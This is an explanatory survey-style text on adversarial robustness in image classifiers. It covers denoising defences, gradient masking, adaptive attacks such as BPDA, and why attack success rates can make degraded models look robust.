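Xie and colleagues added four denoising blocks to a ResNet-152, one after each of its main stages, and trained the whole network together on perturbed images. The training attack took 30 PGD steps of size 1, with a perturbation limit of 16, and targeted a randomly chosen wrong class. It started from the clean image in a fifth of the batches and from a random point within the limit in the rest. The training loss included no clean images. The ResNet-152 without denoising blocks took about 52 hours to train on 128 GPUs.

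For testing, they attacked all 50,000 validation images with the same budget, random target classes as before, and 10 to 2,000 steps. They also trained both designs on clean images only. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | 10-step PGD, adversarial training | 2,000-step PGD, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.91 | 62.32 | 52.5 | 39.2 |
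| ResNet-152 with four denoising blocks | 79.08 | 65.30 | 55.7 | 42.6 |

The blocks raised accuracy by 3.2 points under the short attack and 3.4 points under the long one. Attack success rose little between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, so running the same attack for longer would probably not have changed the results much.

Most of the improvement over earlier work came from the training. The best previous accuracy under a 10-step attack was 27.9%, for an Inception v3 network trained with adversarial logit pairing. A ResNet-101 with no denoising blocks reached 49.7% with Xie and colleagues' version of adversarial training. The comparison is loose because the networks differ in design, but the gap of more than 20 points is far larger than any gain from the denoising blocks.

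The gain from the blocks might also come from their extra parameters. To test this, Xie and colleagues trained a network with four "null" blocks, which keep the 1×1 convolution and the skip connection but have no filter. These have the same number of parameters as the blocks with mean, median or dot-product filters. Under white-box attack, every kind of filter did better than both the null blocks and four additional standard ResNet blocks. The Gaussian version of non-local means did best, slightly ahead of the dot-product version.

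The local filters helped less against black-box attackers, scoring about the same as null blocks. Xie and colleagues used the five best attacks from a 2017 competition, doubled the budget to 32 and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five. The adversarially trained network scored 43.1% without blocks, 44.1% with null blocks, and between 43.6% and 44.4% with mean, median and bilateral filters (a bilateral filter averages only nearby positions with similar features). Non-local means reached 46.4%, and 49.5% with a block after every residual unit.

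A network of this last kind, built on a different base design, won the defence track of the 2018 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses. It classified 50.6% of a secret set of images correctly against all 48 attackers. The runner-up scored 40.8%, and every other team scored under 10%. This was good evidence of resistance to attackers without access to the weights. It was weaker evidence of white-box resistance, because the winning network kept 40.4% accuracy under 100 steps of white-box PGD, compared with 45.5% for the ResNet-152 with only four blocks. The two networks' training settings also differed slightly.

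### Where the clean error comes from

With ordinary training, the denoising filters did not measurably reduce clean accuracy. The non-local blocks changed it by 0.17 points and the other filters by between −0.12 and +0.15, while repeat runs of the plain network differed by up to 0.09. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 16.6 points in the plain network and by 13.8 points in the denoising network.

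The denoising blocks therefore recovered about three points of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training, almost as much as they gained under attack. Boundary error, the share of images that the attack could turn from right to wrong, hardly changed. Under the 2,000-step attack, it was 23.1% without the blocks and 22.7% with them. Under the 10-step attack, it was 9.8% without them and 9.6% with them. The denoising network did better under attack mainly because it classified more clean images correctly.

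Improving both accuracies is still better than trading one for the other, but it doesn't fit the idea that the blocks remove the attacker's noise and leave the rest of the image alone. Xie and colleagues suggest that the blocks help a network to model perturbed images, which ordinary training doesn't include. This would explain why the blocks improved clean accuracy only after adversarial training.

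### A stronger attack on the same network

An attacker given a random target class might have to make the network classify a terrier as a teapot, when another breed of dog would have been much easier. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) reports a test of the published networks on 1,000 images with an untargeted attack, which at each step pushes towards the wrong class that currently has the highest score.

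Under the untargeted attack at the same budget of 16, the denoising network kept 7.5% accuracy and the adversarially trained network without denoising blocks kept 6.3%. Their clean accuracies on these images were 66.8% and 64.1%, respectively. The untargeted attack succeeded on about 89% of the images that the denoising network had classified correctly, while the 2,000-step attack with random targets succeeded on about a third. Most of the resistance in the original tests came from restricting the attack to random targets.

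The paper's explanation is that a budget of 16 is too large for the problem. The attacked images visibly contained parts of objects from other classes, so the perturbation could no longer be assumed to leave the picture essentially the same. The paper therefore also compares newly trained versions of the two designs at a budget of 4. The network with denoising blocks had 69.7% accuracy on clean images and 38.9% under attack, while the one without them had 69.2% and 39.7%.

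Under attack, denoising did better by 12 images in 1,000 at the larger budget and worse by 8 in 1,000 at the smaller one. Samples of this size can't establish which design is better. The results do show that adversarial training gives substantial resistance at a budget of 4, with or without the filters. They give no sign that the three-point advantage carries over to an untargeted attack at that budget.

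### Pixel denoising

Liao and colleagues cleaned the image itself before it reached the classifier. Because small amounts of leftover pixel noise grow inside the network, they trained their denoiser to minimize the difference between the classifier's high-level outputs for the cleaned image and the clean original, rather than the difference in pixels. The denoised images had more pixel noise than the attacked ones. The denoiser had learned to add helpful perturbations as well as remove harmful ones.

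The method seemed to avoid the trade-off almost entirely. Clean accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 76.2%, while accuracy on images perturbed by up to 16 rose from 14.4% to 69.2%. A defence based on the same idea won the 2017 competition against 106 other teams.

The attacker in these tests computed the perturbations from the classifier alone and did not know about the denoiser. Liao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that such attacks should be called "oblivious". Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together, with a budget of only 4. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the attack reached its chosen target class on every image. The attack needed no special technique because the denoiser is a neural network with usable gradients.

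Xie and colleagues contrast this failure with their own filters, which still helped when the attacker computed gradients through them. They take this as a sign that filtering features makes a network harder to fool than filtering pixels does. But the two defences also differ in their training. Liao and colleagues trained their denoiser on 210,000 perturbed images prepared in advance against undefended classifiers, while Xie and colleagues kept generating new attacks during training against the current network, including its filters. Later defences that filter features suggest that the difference in training matters more.

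### MeanSparse

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) adds a filter to a network after adversarial training, with the weights frozen. It is based on the idea that small variations around a feature's mean carry little information for classification but that an attacker can still exploit them. The method runs the training set through the network once to record each channel's mean μ and standard deviation σ. The filter then replaces any value within α·σ of its channel's mean with that mean and leaves other values unchanged.

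For example, suppose a channel has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and α is 0.25. The values 0.4 and 0.6 both become 0.5, so a perturbation that moves the feature from one to the other has no effect. A value of 0.9 does not change.

As α increases, this filter also removes noise first and then signal. Amini and colleagues applied the method to an adversarially trained ImageNet network with 73.6% clean accuracy and 52.2% accuracy under a version of PGD that adapts its step size. With α at 0.25, accuracy under attack rose to 53.9% and clean accuracy fell to 72.8%. With α at 0.5, accuracy fell to 43.1% under attack and 61.8% on clean images. The filter did less harm on CIFAR-10, where a suitable α lowered clean accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

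MeanSparse set a new record on RobustBench under AutoAttack. The leaderboard now also lists results from an attack adapted to MeanSparse's filter. All results are for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

| Base network | Base, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

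Under the adapted attack, both filtered networks score below the networks they were meant to improve. This removes the evidence that the filter helps, but it doesn't prove that the filter does harm, because all of these figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy.

The filter gives an ordinary attack misleading gradients because its output is flat near the mean. A small change to a feature there has no effect, so the gradient is zero, even though a slightly larger change would move the feature out of the flat region and alter the output. The adapted attack uses backward pass differentiable approximation, which computes the network's output with the real filter but replaces the filter with a smooth function when computing gradients. The attacker can then use these gradients to find the direction in which to change the input.

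Amini and colleagues knew that their filter masks gradients and tested for the consequences. They ran Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients, on a smaller network, and the network's accuracy under this attack was about three points higher with the filter than without. They also designed an adaptive attack that avoided changing the features the filter would block. It lowered accuracy only from 53.9% to 53.6%, still above the unfiltered network's 51.6%. These checks were reasonable, but neither revealed the weakness that the later attack exploited.

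The filter also had almost no effect on a network trained without adversarial training. Accuracy at a budget of 8/255 was 0% without the filter and at most 0.01% with it.

### k-Winners-Take-All

MeanSparse masks gradients as a side effect, but Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) masked them on purpose in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*. They wanted to make adversarial images hard to find rather than eliminate them. They replaced the usual activation function, which sets negative values to zero, with one that keeps only the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero.

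With k = 2, the values 5.00, 3.01, 3.00 and 1.00 become 5.00, 3.01, 0 and 0. If a perturbation raises the third value by just 0.02, to 3.02, the output becomes 5.00, 0, 3.02 and 0, so one feature switches off and another switches on. Over many layers, such jumps become so frequent that the gradient at one point gives almost no information about the network's output a short distance away.

Xiao and colleagues reported higher accuracy under white-box attack for every network they tried, with and without adversarial training. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 50.0% with adversarial training and 13.1% without. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0.16% with adversarial training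 and 0% without.

The first result is more telling, because adversarial training alone gives a CIFAR-10 network robust accuracy of more than 40%. The new activation function removed nearly all of that benefit. Its jumps kept the attack used during training from finding good adversarial images, so the network never learned to resist them. RobustBench lists a different k-Winners-Take-All network with 79.28% clean accuracy, which is lower than that of the standard PGD-trained network. Its robust accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% after further attacks that included 30 restarts of Square Attack.

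### Newer feature-level defences

More recent defences have repeated parts of this history. Ensemble Everything Everywhere feeds a network several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions, attaches a classifier to each of several intermediate layers and combines their answers, so that an attacker who fools one layer may not fool the others. It needs no adversarial training. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained it from the published code and measured 88.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 61.8% under AutoAttack. Their adapted attacks lowered accuracy to about 11%. On the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy under attack fell from 47.9% to about 14%. They tested only 100 images per dataset, but the 50-point drop on CIFAR-10 is far larger than sampling error.

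Most other recent proposals keep adversarial training and add a small module to the network. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these with its own module, A3, on the same ResNet-18. CAS and CIFS suppress channels that seem to carry non-robust features, meaning patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. FSR and FTA2C try to repair such features instead. FPCM treats high and low frequencies separately, and EMFF uses uncertainty estimates from several layers.

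A3 divides the channels into two groups with a learned mask and shrinks each group by a factor that depends on how active the masked channels are. If the factor is 0.8, the masked channels keep 20% of their strength and the others keep 80%. During training, the module also computes an amplified version of the same features, and the loss is lower when the shrunken version classifies better than the amplified one. Only the shrunken version is used for predictions. Gonçalves and colleagues made the mask differentiable because they knew how k-Winners-Take-All had failed.

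The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, in percent, at a budget of 8/255.

| Module added to PGD training | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.04 | 49.12 | 44.28 |
| CAS | 82.45 | 50.02 | 43.40 |
| CIFS | 80.62 | 51.30 | 43.65 |
| FSR | 82.78 | 51.45 | 45.92 |
| FPCM | 85.51 | 49.92 | 46.14 |
| EMFF | 81.82 | 51.04 | 45.84 |
| FTA2C | 82.35 | 52.03 | 45.42 |
| A3 | 84.37 | 58.66 | 47.28 |

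Every module improved accuracy under 20-step PGD, but two of the seven lowered it under AutoAttack. Six of the seven raised clean error, by 0.7 to 4.4 points. CIFS made the network less accurate both on clean images and under AutoAttack, yet it lowered the attack success rate from the plain network's 48% to 46%, because the network classified fewer clean images correctly and so left fewer to attack.

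A3 has the best result under AutoAttack, three points above the plain network, and loses 0.7 points on clean images. But its accuracy is 11.4 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, compared with 4.8 points for the plain network. Much of its advantage under PGD therefore reflects the weakness of that attack, and a gap this wide is a reason to suspect that the module hides some of its gradients. The three-point gain under AutoAttack comes from its inventors' own tests with a standard attack. MeanSparse's gains of 1.0 and 1.6 points had the same kind of support until someone adapted an attack to it.

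## When low attack success reflects a degraded model

A model can have a low attack success rate without being robust. CIFS lowered the attack success rate of a PGD-trained network while making the network less accurate both on clean images and under AutoAttack. Attacks fail on a model whose answers barely depend on its input, and they can fail more often on a model that gets only the easiest images right.

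### The constant classifier

In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues call a classifier "trivially perturbation-robust" if it gives the same answer for every input. On CIFAR-10, such a classifier would have 10% clean accuracy, 10% robust accuracy and an attack success rate of 0. In this case, the low robust accuracy shows that the classifier is poor, since even the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues reaches 44%.

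Robust accuracy doesn't always expose a degraded model. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the data lie on a line divided into alternating negative and positive strips. A constant classifier has a robust error of 50%, while the perfectly accurate one has a robust error of 100%. No classifier can have a robust error below 50%, because each point in a negative strip can be paired with the point one strip's width to its right, which is in a positive strip, and the attacker can turn either point into the other. If a classifier labels every permitted perturbation of the first point negative, it also labels the second point negative, which is wrong. It can therefore be correct under attack on at most one point in each pair.

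This argument works only because the perturbation budget is as wide as a strip, so a permitted perturbation can change the true label. Suppose the budget is a tenth of a strip's width instead. The accurate classifier now fails only on points within that distance of an edge. These make up a fifth of the line, ignoring its two ends, so the accurate classifier's robust error is 20%, while the constant classifier's is still 50%. The two robust errors are equal when the budget is a quarter of a strip's width. The attack success rate, however, is lower for the constant classifier at every budget. With a budget of a tenth of a strip's width, it is 0% for the constant classifier and 20% for the accurate one.

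### Errors alone do not stop an attack

A model with many clean errors can still be easy to attack. Say an ordinary network classifies 1,000 test images correctly but misclassifies all of them under attack. If we picked 350 of the images at random and altered the network to give a fixed wrong answer on them and on every input within the perturbation budget of them, its clean accuracy would fall to 65%, about the same as that of the denoising network of Xie and colleagues. The attack would still succeed on all of the other 650 images, because the network would be as sensitive as before around each of them. Its attack success rate would be 100% and its robust accuracy would be 0%.

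Real networks can have the same combination. Dong and colleagues tested DeepDefense, a training method that penalises a network when small perturbations are enough to fool it. The network had 79.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but an iterative attack at a budget of 8/255 reduced its accuracy to zero, as it did for an ordinary network. DeepDefense was designed for a different limit on perturbations, so this result doesn't refute its original claims. Compressing images as JPEG files before classification gave 80.9% clean accuracy and 3.2% accuracy under the same attack, an attack success rate of 96%. Both defences made more clean errors than PGD training and were far less resistant to the attack.

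A similar result comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants altered images in the training set so that the model misclassifies one chosen image. *SAGE* (2026) compares defences that remove suspicious training images, and measures attack success as the share of trials in which the chosen image receives the attacker's label. In one setting, the defence EPIC lowered test accuracy from 61.5% to 55.7% but left attack success at 30%. Deep k-NN lowered accuracy almost as much, to 55.8%, and reduced attack success to 20%. SAGE's own defence reduced it to 10% with no loss of accuracy. The paper also reports how much of the training set each defence removed and how much of that was harmless, because a defence can suppress attacks by discarding so much good data that the model gets worse.

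### Which images a weaker model still gets right

Counting only correctly classified images, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do, keeps ordinary errors out of the attack success rate, but it gives each model its own set of images. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, uses notation that shows the rate's dependence on the model and warns against directly comparing attack success rates from different papers. It gives the example of two published rates against an Inception v3 network, 92.2% for Square Attack and 100% for ZO-ADMM. These rates alone do not establish which attack is stronger, because the papers may have used different threat models.

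The choice of images can lower the attack success rate without making any answer more stable. Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly, with margins of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. The margin is the true class's score minus the highest score of any wrong class, and the model is wrong when the margin is zero or less. The attack can lower any margin by 3. The table compares this model with three worse versions that each get three clean images wrong.

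| Model | Correct when clean | Changed by the attack | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 3 | 30% | 70% |
| Wrong on the images with margins 1, 2 and 3 | 7 | 0 | 0% | 70% |
| Wrong on the images with margins 2, 5 and 8 | 7 | 2 | 29% | 50% |
| Every margin lowered by 3 | 7 | 3 | 43% | 40% |

If the model misclassifies the three images with the smallest margins even without an attack, its attack success rate drops from 30% to zero, but its robust accuracy stays at 70%. The attack would have succeeded on those three images anyway, so they only move from boundary error to clean error. Because of this selection effect, the images a weaker model still classifies correctly may be mainly easy ones, which lie far from its decision boundary and are harder to attack.

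Higher clean error doesn't always lower the attack success rate. If the network misclassifies more clean images at random, the rate stays about the same, and if every margin shrinks, the rate rises. PGD training can produce the selection effect because its objective doesn't reward a correct clean answer that the attack will overturn. Misclassifying the clean version of such an image therefore doesn't increase robust error.

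The same effect can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose model A classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and still classifies 450 of those correctly under attack, while model B classifies 450 correctly and 400 of those under attack. A is more accurate both with and without the attack. But the attack success rate is 50% for A and 11% for B, so B seems more than four times as resistant.

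We also can't tell from these totals which model is more resistant on the images that both classify correctly. Suppose that A gets all of B's 450 images right. The published totals are consistent with either 420 or 300 of them surviving the attack on A. If 420 survive, A's attack success rate on the shared images is 7%, lower than B's 11%, and nearly all of A's boundary errors are on images that B misclassifies even without an attack. If 300 survive, A's rate on the shared images is 33%, and B is more resistant on them.

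Djilani and colleagues count changed predictions among all images, so a weaker model isn't scored on fewer of them. But a confident wrong answer that the attack can't change then counts in the model's favour, so the constant classifier still gets a perfect score.

### Published results as attack success rates

The clearest real case of low attack success in a degraded model is a network with a mathematical guarantee of robustness. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for training such networks, called CROWN-IBP. It computes limits on the network's outputs that hold for every permitted perturbation, whereas PGD searches for harmful perturbations.

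The basic version, interval bound propagation, works forward through the network. Suppose two pixels have values of 0.5 and 0.4, the budget is 0.03, and a feature is twice the first pixel minus the second. The feature is 0.6 on the clean image. The attacker can move it by at most 2 × 0.03 + 1 × 0.03 = 0.09, so it must lie between 0.51 and 0.69. The next layer takes these ranges as its input, and so on up to the class scores. If the true class scores higher than every other class everywhere within the final ranges, the network's answer on that image is provably safe. The method treats each feature as if it could reach its limit independently, so the ranges are often wider than necessary. CROWN-IBP adds a tighter type of bound, mostly early in training, when the simple ranges are loosest.

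The table gives attack success rates calculated from published results. The first three rows use CIFAR-10 figures from RobustBench at a budget of 8/255. The last two use the ImageNet networks of Xie and colleagues, attacked with 2,000 steps of PGD with random targets and a budget of 16. The last column gives the share of robust errors that the network makes even without an attack.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate | Clean error as a share of robust error |
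|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 49% | 23% |
| CROWN-IBP | 44.73% | 32.64% | 27% | 82% |
| WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21% | 24% |
| ResNet-152, adversarially trained | 62.32% | 39.2% | 37% | 62% |
| The same with denoising blocks | 65.30% | 42.6% | 35% | 60% |

The CROWN-IBP network has a much lower attack success rate than the PGD-trained one, but it also gives 11 fewer correct answers per 100 images under attack and 42 fewer without an attack. The correct answers it does give are stable. A weak attack can't explain the low rate, because the network provably keeps 32.24% accuracy under every permitted perturbation, so its true attack success rate must be between 27% and 28%.

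For the denoising network, clean error makes up 34.7 of the 57.4 points of robust error. Its attack success rate of 35% reflects only the remaining 22.7 points. The earlier figure of 34% used the clean accuracy that Dong and colleagues measured on a sample of 1,000 images. The 2024 network has both the lowest attack success rate and the lowest clean error in the table, so a low attack success rate alone does not show that a model is degraded.

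These conversions assume that an image the network misclassifies when clean stays misclassified under attack. This may not quite hold for the two ImageNet networks, because Xie and colleagues scored all 50,000 perturbed images, including those misclassified when clean. If images that were wrong when clean but right under attack made up one percentage point of the denoising network's 42.6% accuracy under attack, its attack success rate would be 36% instead of 35%, which would not change the comparison.

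The CROWN-IBP experiments also allow a more controlled comparison, because Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained the same network design with different weights on the clean loss. In one version, the weight on clean images fell from 1 to 0.5 during training. In another, the loss after warm-up included only the worst-case bounds. They then attacked each network with 200 steps of PGD.

| Budget | Clean loss in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Attack success rate |
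|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | Included | 54.53% | 34.26% | 37% |
| 8/255 | Left out | 45.98% | 34.58% | 25% |
| 16/255 | Included | 43.27% | 25.13% | 42% |
| 16/255 | Left out | 32.83% | 24.24% | 26% |

At the smaller budget, leaving out the clean loss cut attack success by a third but left accuracy under attack almost unchanged. Boundary error fell by 8.9 points while clean error rose by 8.6, so nearly all of the apparent gain came from images the network now got wrong without an attack. At the larger budget, the network with the much lower attack success rate was also slightly less accurate under attack. Leaving out the clean loss did raise provable accuracy, by 2.6 points at the smaller budget and 0.9 at the larger one.

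### When susceptibility falls and robust error rises

A defence can even lower susceptibility while making the model worse under attack than it was before. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, start from an inequality:

robust error ≤ clean error + susceptibility

Unlike boundary error, susceptibility includes some images that the model misclassifies even without an attack, so adding it to clean error counts those images twice. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, clean error was 35% and susceptibility was 31%, which add up to 66%, while robust error was 57%. The 9-point difference comes from the 90 misclassified images whose predicted class the attack also changed. Low susceptibility therefore guarantees low robust error only if clean error is low too.

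Clarysse and colleagues trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto random backgrounds. The attacker could darken or brighten the bird but not the background. With only 20 training images, a larger budget in adversarial training lowered susceptibility slightly but raised clean error by more, so robust error rose. The results were similar when the attacker could add motion blur to the bird, and on small subsets of CIFAR-10 when the attacker could black out a 2 × 2 square of pixels. On the CIFAR-10 subsets, searching more thoroughly for the worst square during training increased robust error further.

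They explain this with a linear model. In one of their simulations, each input has 1,000 coordinates. The first is +6 for one class and −6 for the other, and the rest are random noise. The attacker can change only the first coordinate. The training set has just 50 inputs, so the noise alone can separate the two classes perfectly in the training data, though it is useless on new inputs. Training picks the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Relative to the weights on the noise, which don't depend on the budget, the weight on the informative coordinate is proportional to

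12 − 2ε

where ε is the training budget. With no adversarial training this is 12, and with a budget of 4.5 it is 3. The attack makes the informative coordinate look less useful during training, so the classifier relies more on noise.

As the training budget approaches 6, the weight on the informative coordinate approaches zero. In the limit, an attacker who can change only that coordinate can't alter any prediction, so susceptibility is zero, but the classifier is right only half the time. Clarysse and colleagues prove that when there are fewer training inputs than noise coordinates, robust error in this model rises steadily with the training budget.

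This outcome occurs only when training data is scarce and the attacks remove information about the class itself, such as by covering part of the object. On the waterbird images, adversarial training against changes in lighting did harm with fewer than 200 training images but helped with enough of them. The PGD-trained networks did not have this problem on the full CIFAR-10 training set, where robust error fell from 100% to 56%. The result shows that a drop in susceptibility is not enough to establish an improvement, but it doesn't mean that adversarial training usually makes robustness worse.

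### Excessive invariance

Every measure so far assumes that a perturbation leaves the true class unchanged. If a perturbation turns a 3 into a 5, a model that still classifies it as a 3 is wrong, but the attack success rate and robust accuracy both count the classification as correct. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call this fault excessive invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They found that they could change the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing a network's hidden activations. Ordinary networks therefore have the fault too, and Jacobsen and colleagues trace it partly to the standard training loss.

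The constant classifier is the extreme case, since it gives every image the same answer. A less obvious case is an MNIST classifier that first turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Most pixels in MNIST are nearly black or nearly white, so small perturbations rarely affect the result. But the same step can make a 1 and a 4 identical to the classifier even though they look completely different to a person.

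A model can have this fault and still be almost perfectly accurate. Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) used a classifier that separates points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. It measures each point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the dimensions, and its test accuracy is nearly 100%. An attacker can create an ordinary adversarial example by shifting some of an outer point's length into the ignored dimensions, so that the point stays on the outer sphere but the classifier assigns it to the inner one. The attacker can also add length to an inner point in the ignored dimensions until it reaches the outer sphere. The classifier's answer doesn't change, although it should. Testing only for changed predictions would miss this second problem.

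Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this on real MNIST classifiers. For each digit, they found the most similar training image of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and changed the digit towards it within the perturbation budget. They asked 40 people to label the results. At a budget of 0.3, people saw a different digit in 21 of 100 images. On those images, an undefended network agreed with the new human label 33% of the time, but a network trained with PGD at that budget never did.

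The clearest example is a CROWN-IBP network proven to be at least 87% accurate on MNIST at a budget of 0.4. On 100 images changed automatically within that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with human labels only 63% of the time. On 50 images that one of the researchers changed by hand, it agreed with human labels 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps its answer, which is undesirable when the budget is large enough to change the digit.

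Clean accuracy did not reveal the problem, because every network in the main comparison had 99%. Tramèr and colleagues explain this by overly robust features, which predict the label in the dataset and survive large perturbations but have little to do with what makes a digit a 3 or a 5. The number of bright pixels, for instance, helps to identify an 8 in MNIST even after a perturbation of 0.4, but would presumably be a poor guide to 8s in general. A dataset of neat, centred digits contains few images that a network relying on such a pattern would misclassify.

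Networks trained at larger budgets agreed with people less often on the changed images, and agreement fell somewhat even at budgets below 0.1. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, but at large budgets these networks still did worse than an undefended one.

It is less clear how much this matters for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, but that is about three times the usual budget of 8/255. They also cite an ImageNet example in which a perturbation of 16/255 can make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and cats and shower curtains are both ImageNet classes. Xie and colleagues used the same budget of 16/255, so some of the failures in their tests may involve images whose true class is open to dispute. A random perturbation of that size has no such effect, so size alone doesn't determine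 whether a perturbation changes the class.

### Checks for a degraded model

Carlini and colleagues recommend that every evaluation report clean accuracy alongside the results under attack. They point out that if attacks are rare and their consequences mild, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable. The two figures can be combined for a given rate of attack. If a share p of all inputs comes from an attacker as strong as AutoAttack, and all errors are equally costly, then

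total error = clean error + p × boundary error

If a fraction p of inputs are attacks, the total error is 12.9% + p × 43.1% for the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network and 5.2% + p × 94.8% for the ordinary network. The PGD-trained network has the lower total error once attacks make up more than about 15% of inputs. The CROWN-IBP network has a low attack success rate, but its total error is 55.3% + p × 12.1%, which is higher than the PGD-trained network's for every value of p. Someone who needs a proof of robustness for individual images might still prefer it.

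One should compare the stability of two models' correct answers by attacking only the images that both classify correctly, and report how many there are. For models A and B, this would distinguish a real advantage for B from the selection effect. This requires per-image results, which published averages don't provide. The comparison also has to appear next to the results on the full test set, because a model that classifies very few images correctly could still be more stable on the shared ones.

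A curve of accuracy against the perturbation budget also helps, because it starts at clean accuracy and so shows whether a model with a low attack success rate was already inaccurate without an attack. The constant classifier's curve is a flat line at the level of guessing. Carlini and colleagues advise increasing the budget until the attack succeeds on every image, and checking that accuracy falls to the level of random guessing when the distortion is large. If it doesn't, the attack may be failing for technical reasons, or the model may be insensitive to changes that should affect its predictions.

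The MNIST guarantee would look suspicious on such a curve because accuracy has to drop sharply between budgets of 0.4 and 0.5. Accuracy is provably at least 87% at 0.4, but at 0.5 every image can become the same grey square, so accuracy can be no better than that of a constant guess. Before treating high accuracy at 0.4 as a strength, one would want to inspect the perturbed digits to see whether they still belong to their original classes.

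## When a failed attack shows resistance and when it does not

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy because an attack tests few of the permitted perturbations. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which allows roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ perturbed images. A 20-step attack evaluates about 20 of them and can easily miss one that would fool the network.

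Random testing would give a much looser bound. Carlini and colleagues point out that a system that fails once in a billion trials has less than a 0.1% chance of failing in a million trials. PGD searches far better because it uses the gradient to choose a direction, but this makes it depend on the gradient being useful.

Running several attacks tightens the upper bound on robust accuracy if you combine the results image by image. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 clean images correctly, and one attack fools it on 400 of them and another on 450. Taken separately, the attacks give robust accuracies of 60% and 55%. If the two sets of images don't overlap, the true figure is at most 15%.

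### Searches that stop too early

Adversarial logit pairing, a defence from 2018, trains a network on clean and perturbed versions of each image and penalises it when its class scores for the two differ. Its originally reported accuracy on ImageNet was 27.9% against PGD with random targets at a budget of 16/255. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran PGD for many more steps under the same threat model, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The loss around the images was bumpy, so PGD needed more steps to find perturbations that fooled the network.

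The defence provided almost no resistance to attack, and it also raised clean error. Dong and colleagues measured 49.0% clean accuracy for a public version of the network, the lowest of the eight ImageNet models they tested.

Plotting accuracy against the number of steps would have exposed this problem, and Dong and colleagues recommend such a curve for every evaluation. If accuracy is still falling at the last step, the attack was too short. A flat curve is weaker evidence because it shows only that this attack has stopped improving. The curve for Xie and colleagues' denoising network was nearly flat by 2,000 steps, yet an attack with a different goal fooled the network far more often.

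### Gradient masking

A network's gradients are masked if they mislead or stall an attack even though adversarial images exist. The simplest way to mask them is to multiply the network's class scores by a large number.

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat a score of 2 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog". The cross-entropy loss is about 0.2, and PGD can follow its gradient to increase it. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 100 changes the scores to 200 and 50. The loss is then about e⁻¹⁵⁰, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and so does the gradient. PGD stays at its starting point and fails. But the same class still has the highest score for every input, so every image that fooled the original network also fools the new one. Robust accuracy is unchanged, and an attacker can recover the gradient by dividing the scores by 100.

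Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, found this problem in a published defence. They attacked 19 CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attack, using a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and varied only the loss the attack maximises. A network by Mustafa and colleagues had unusually large output scores. Its accuracy was 19.12% when the attack used cross-entropy and 0.10% when it used the plain difference between two scores.

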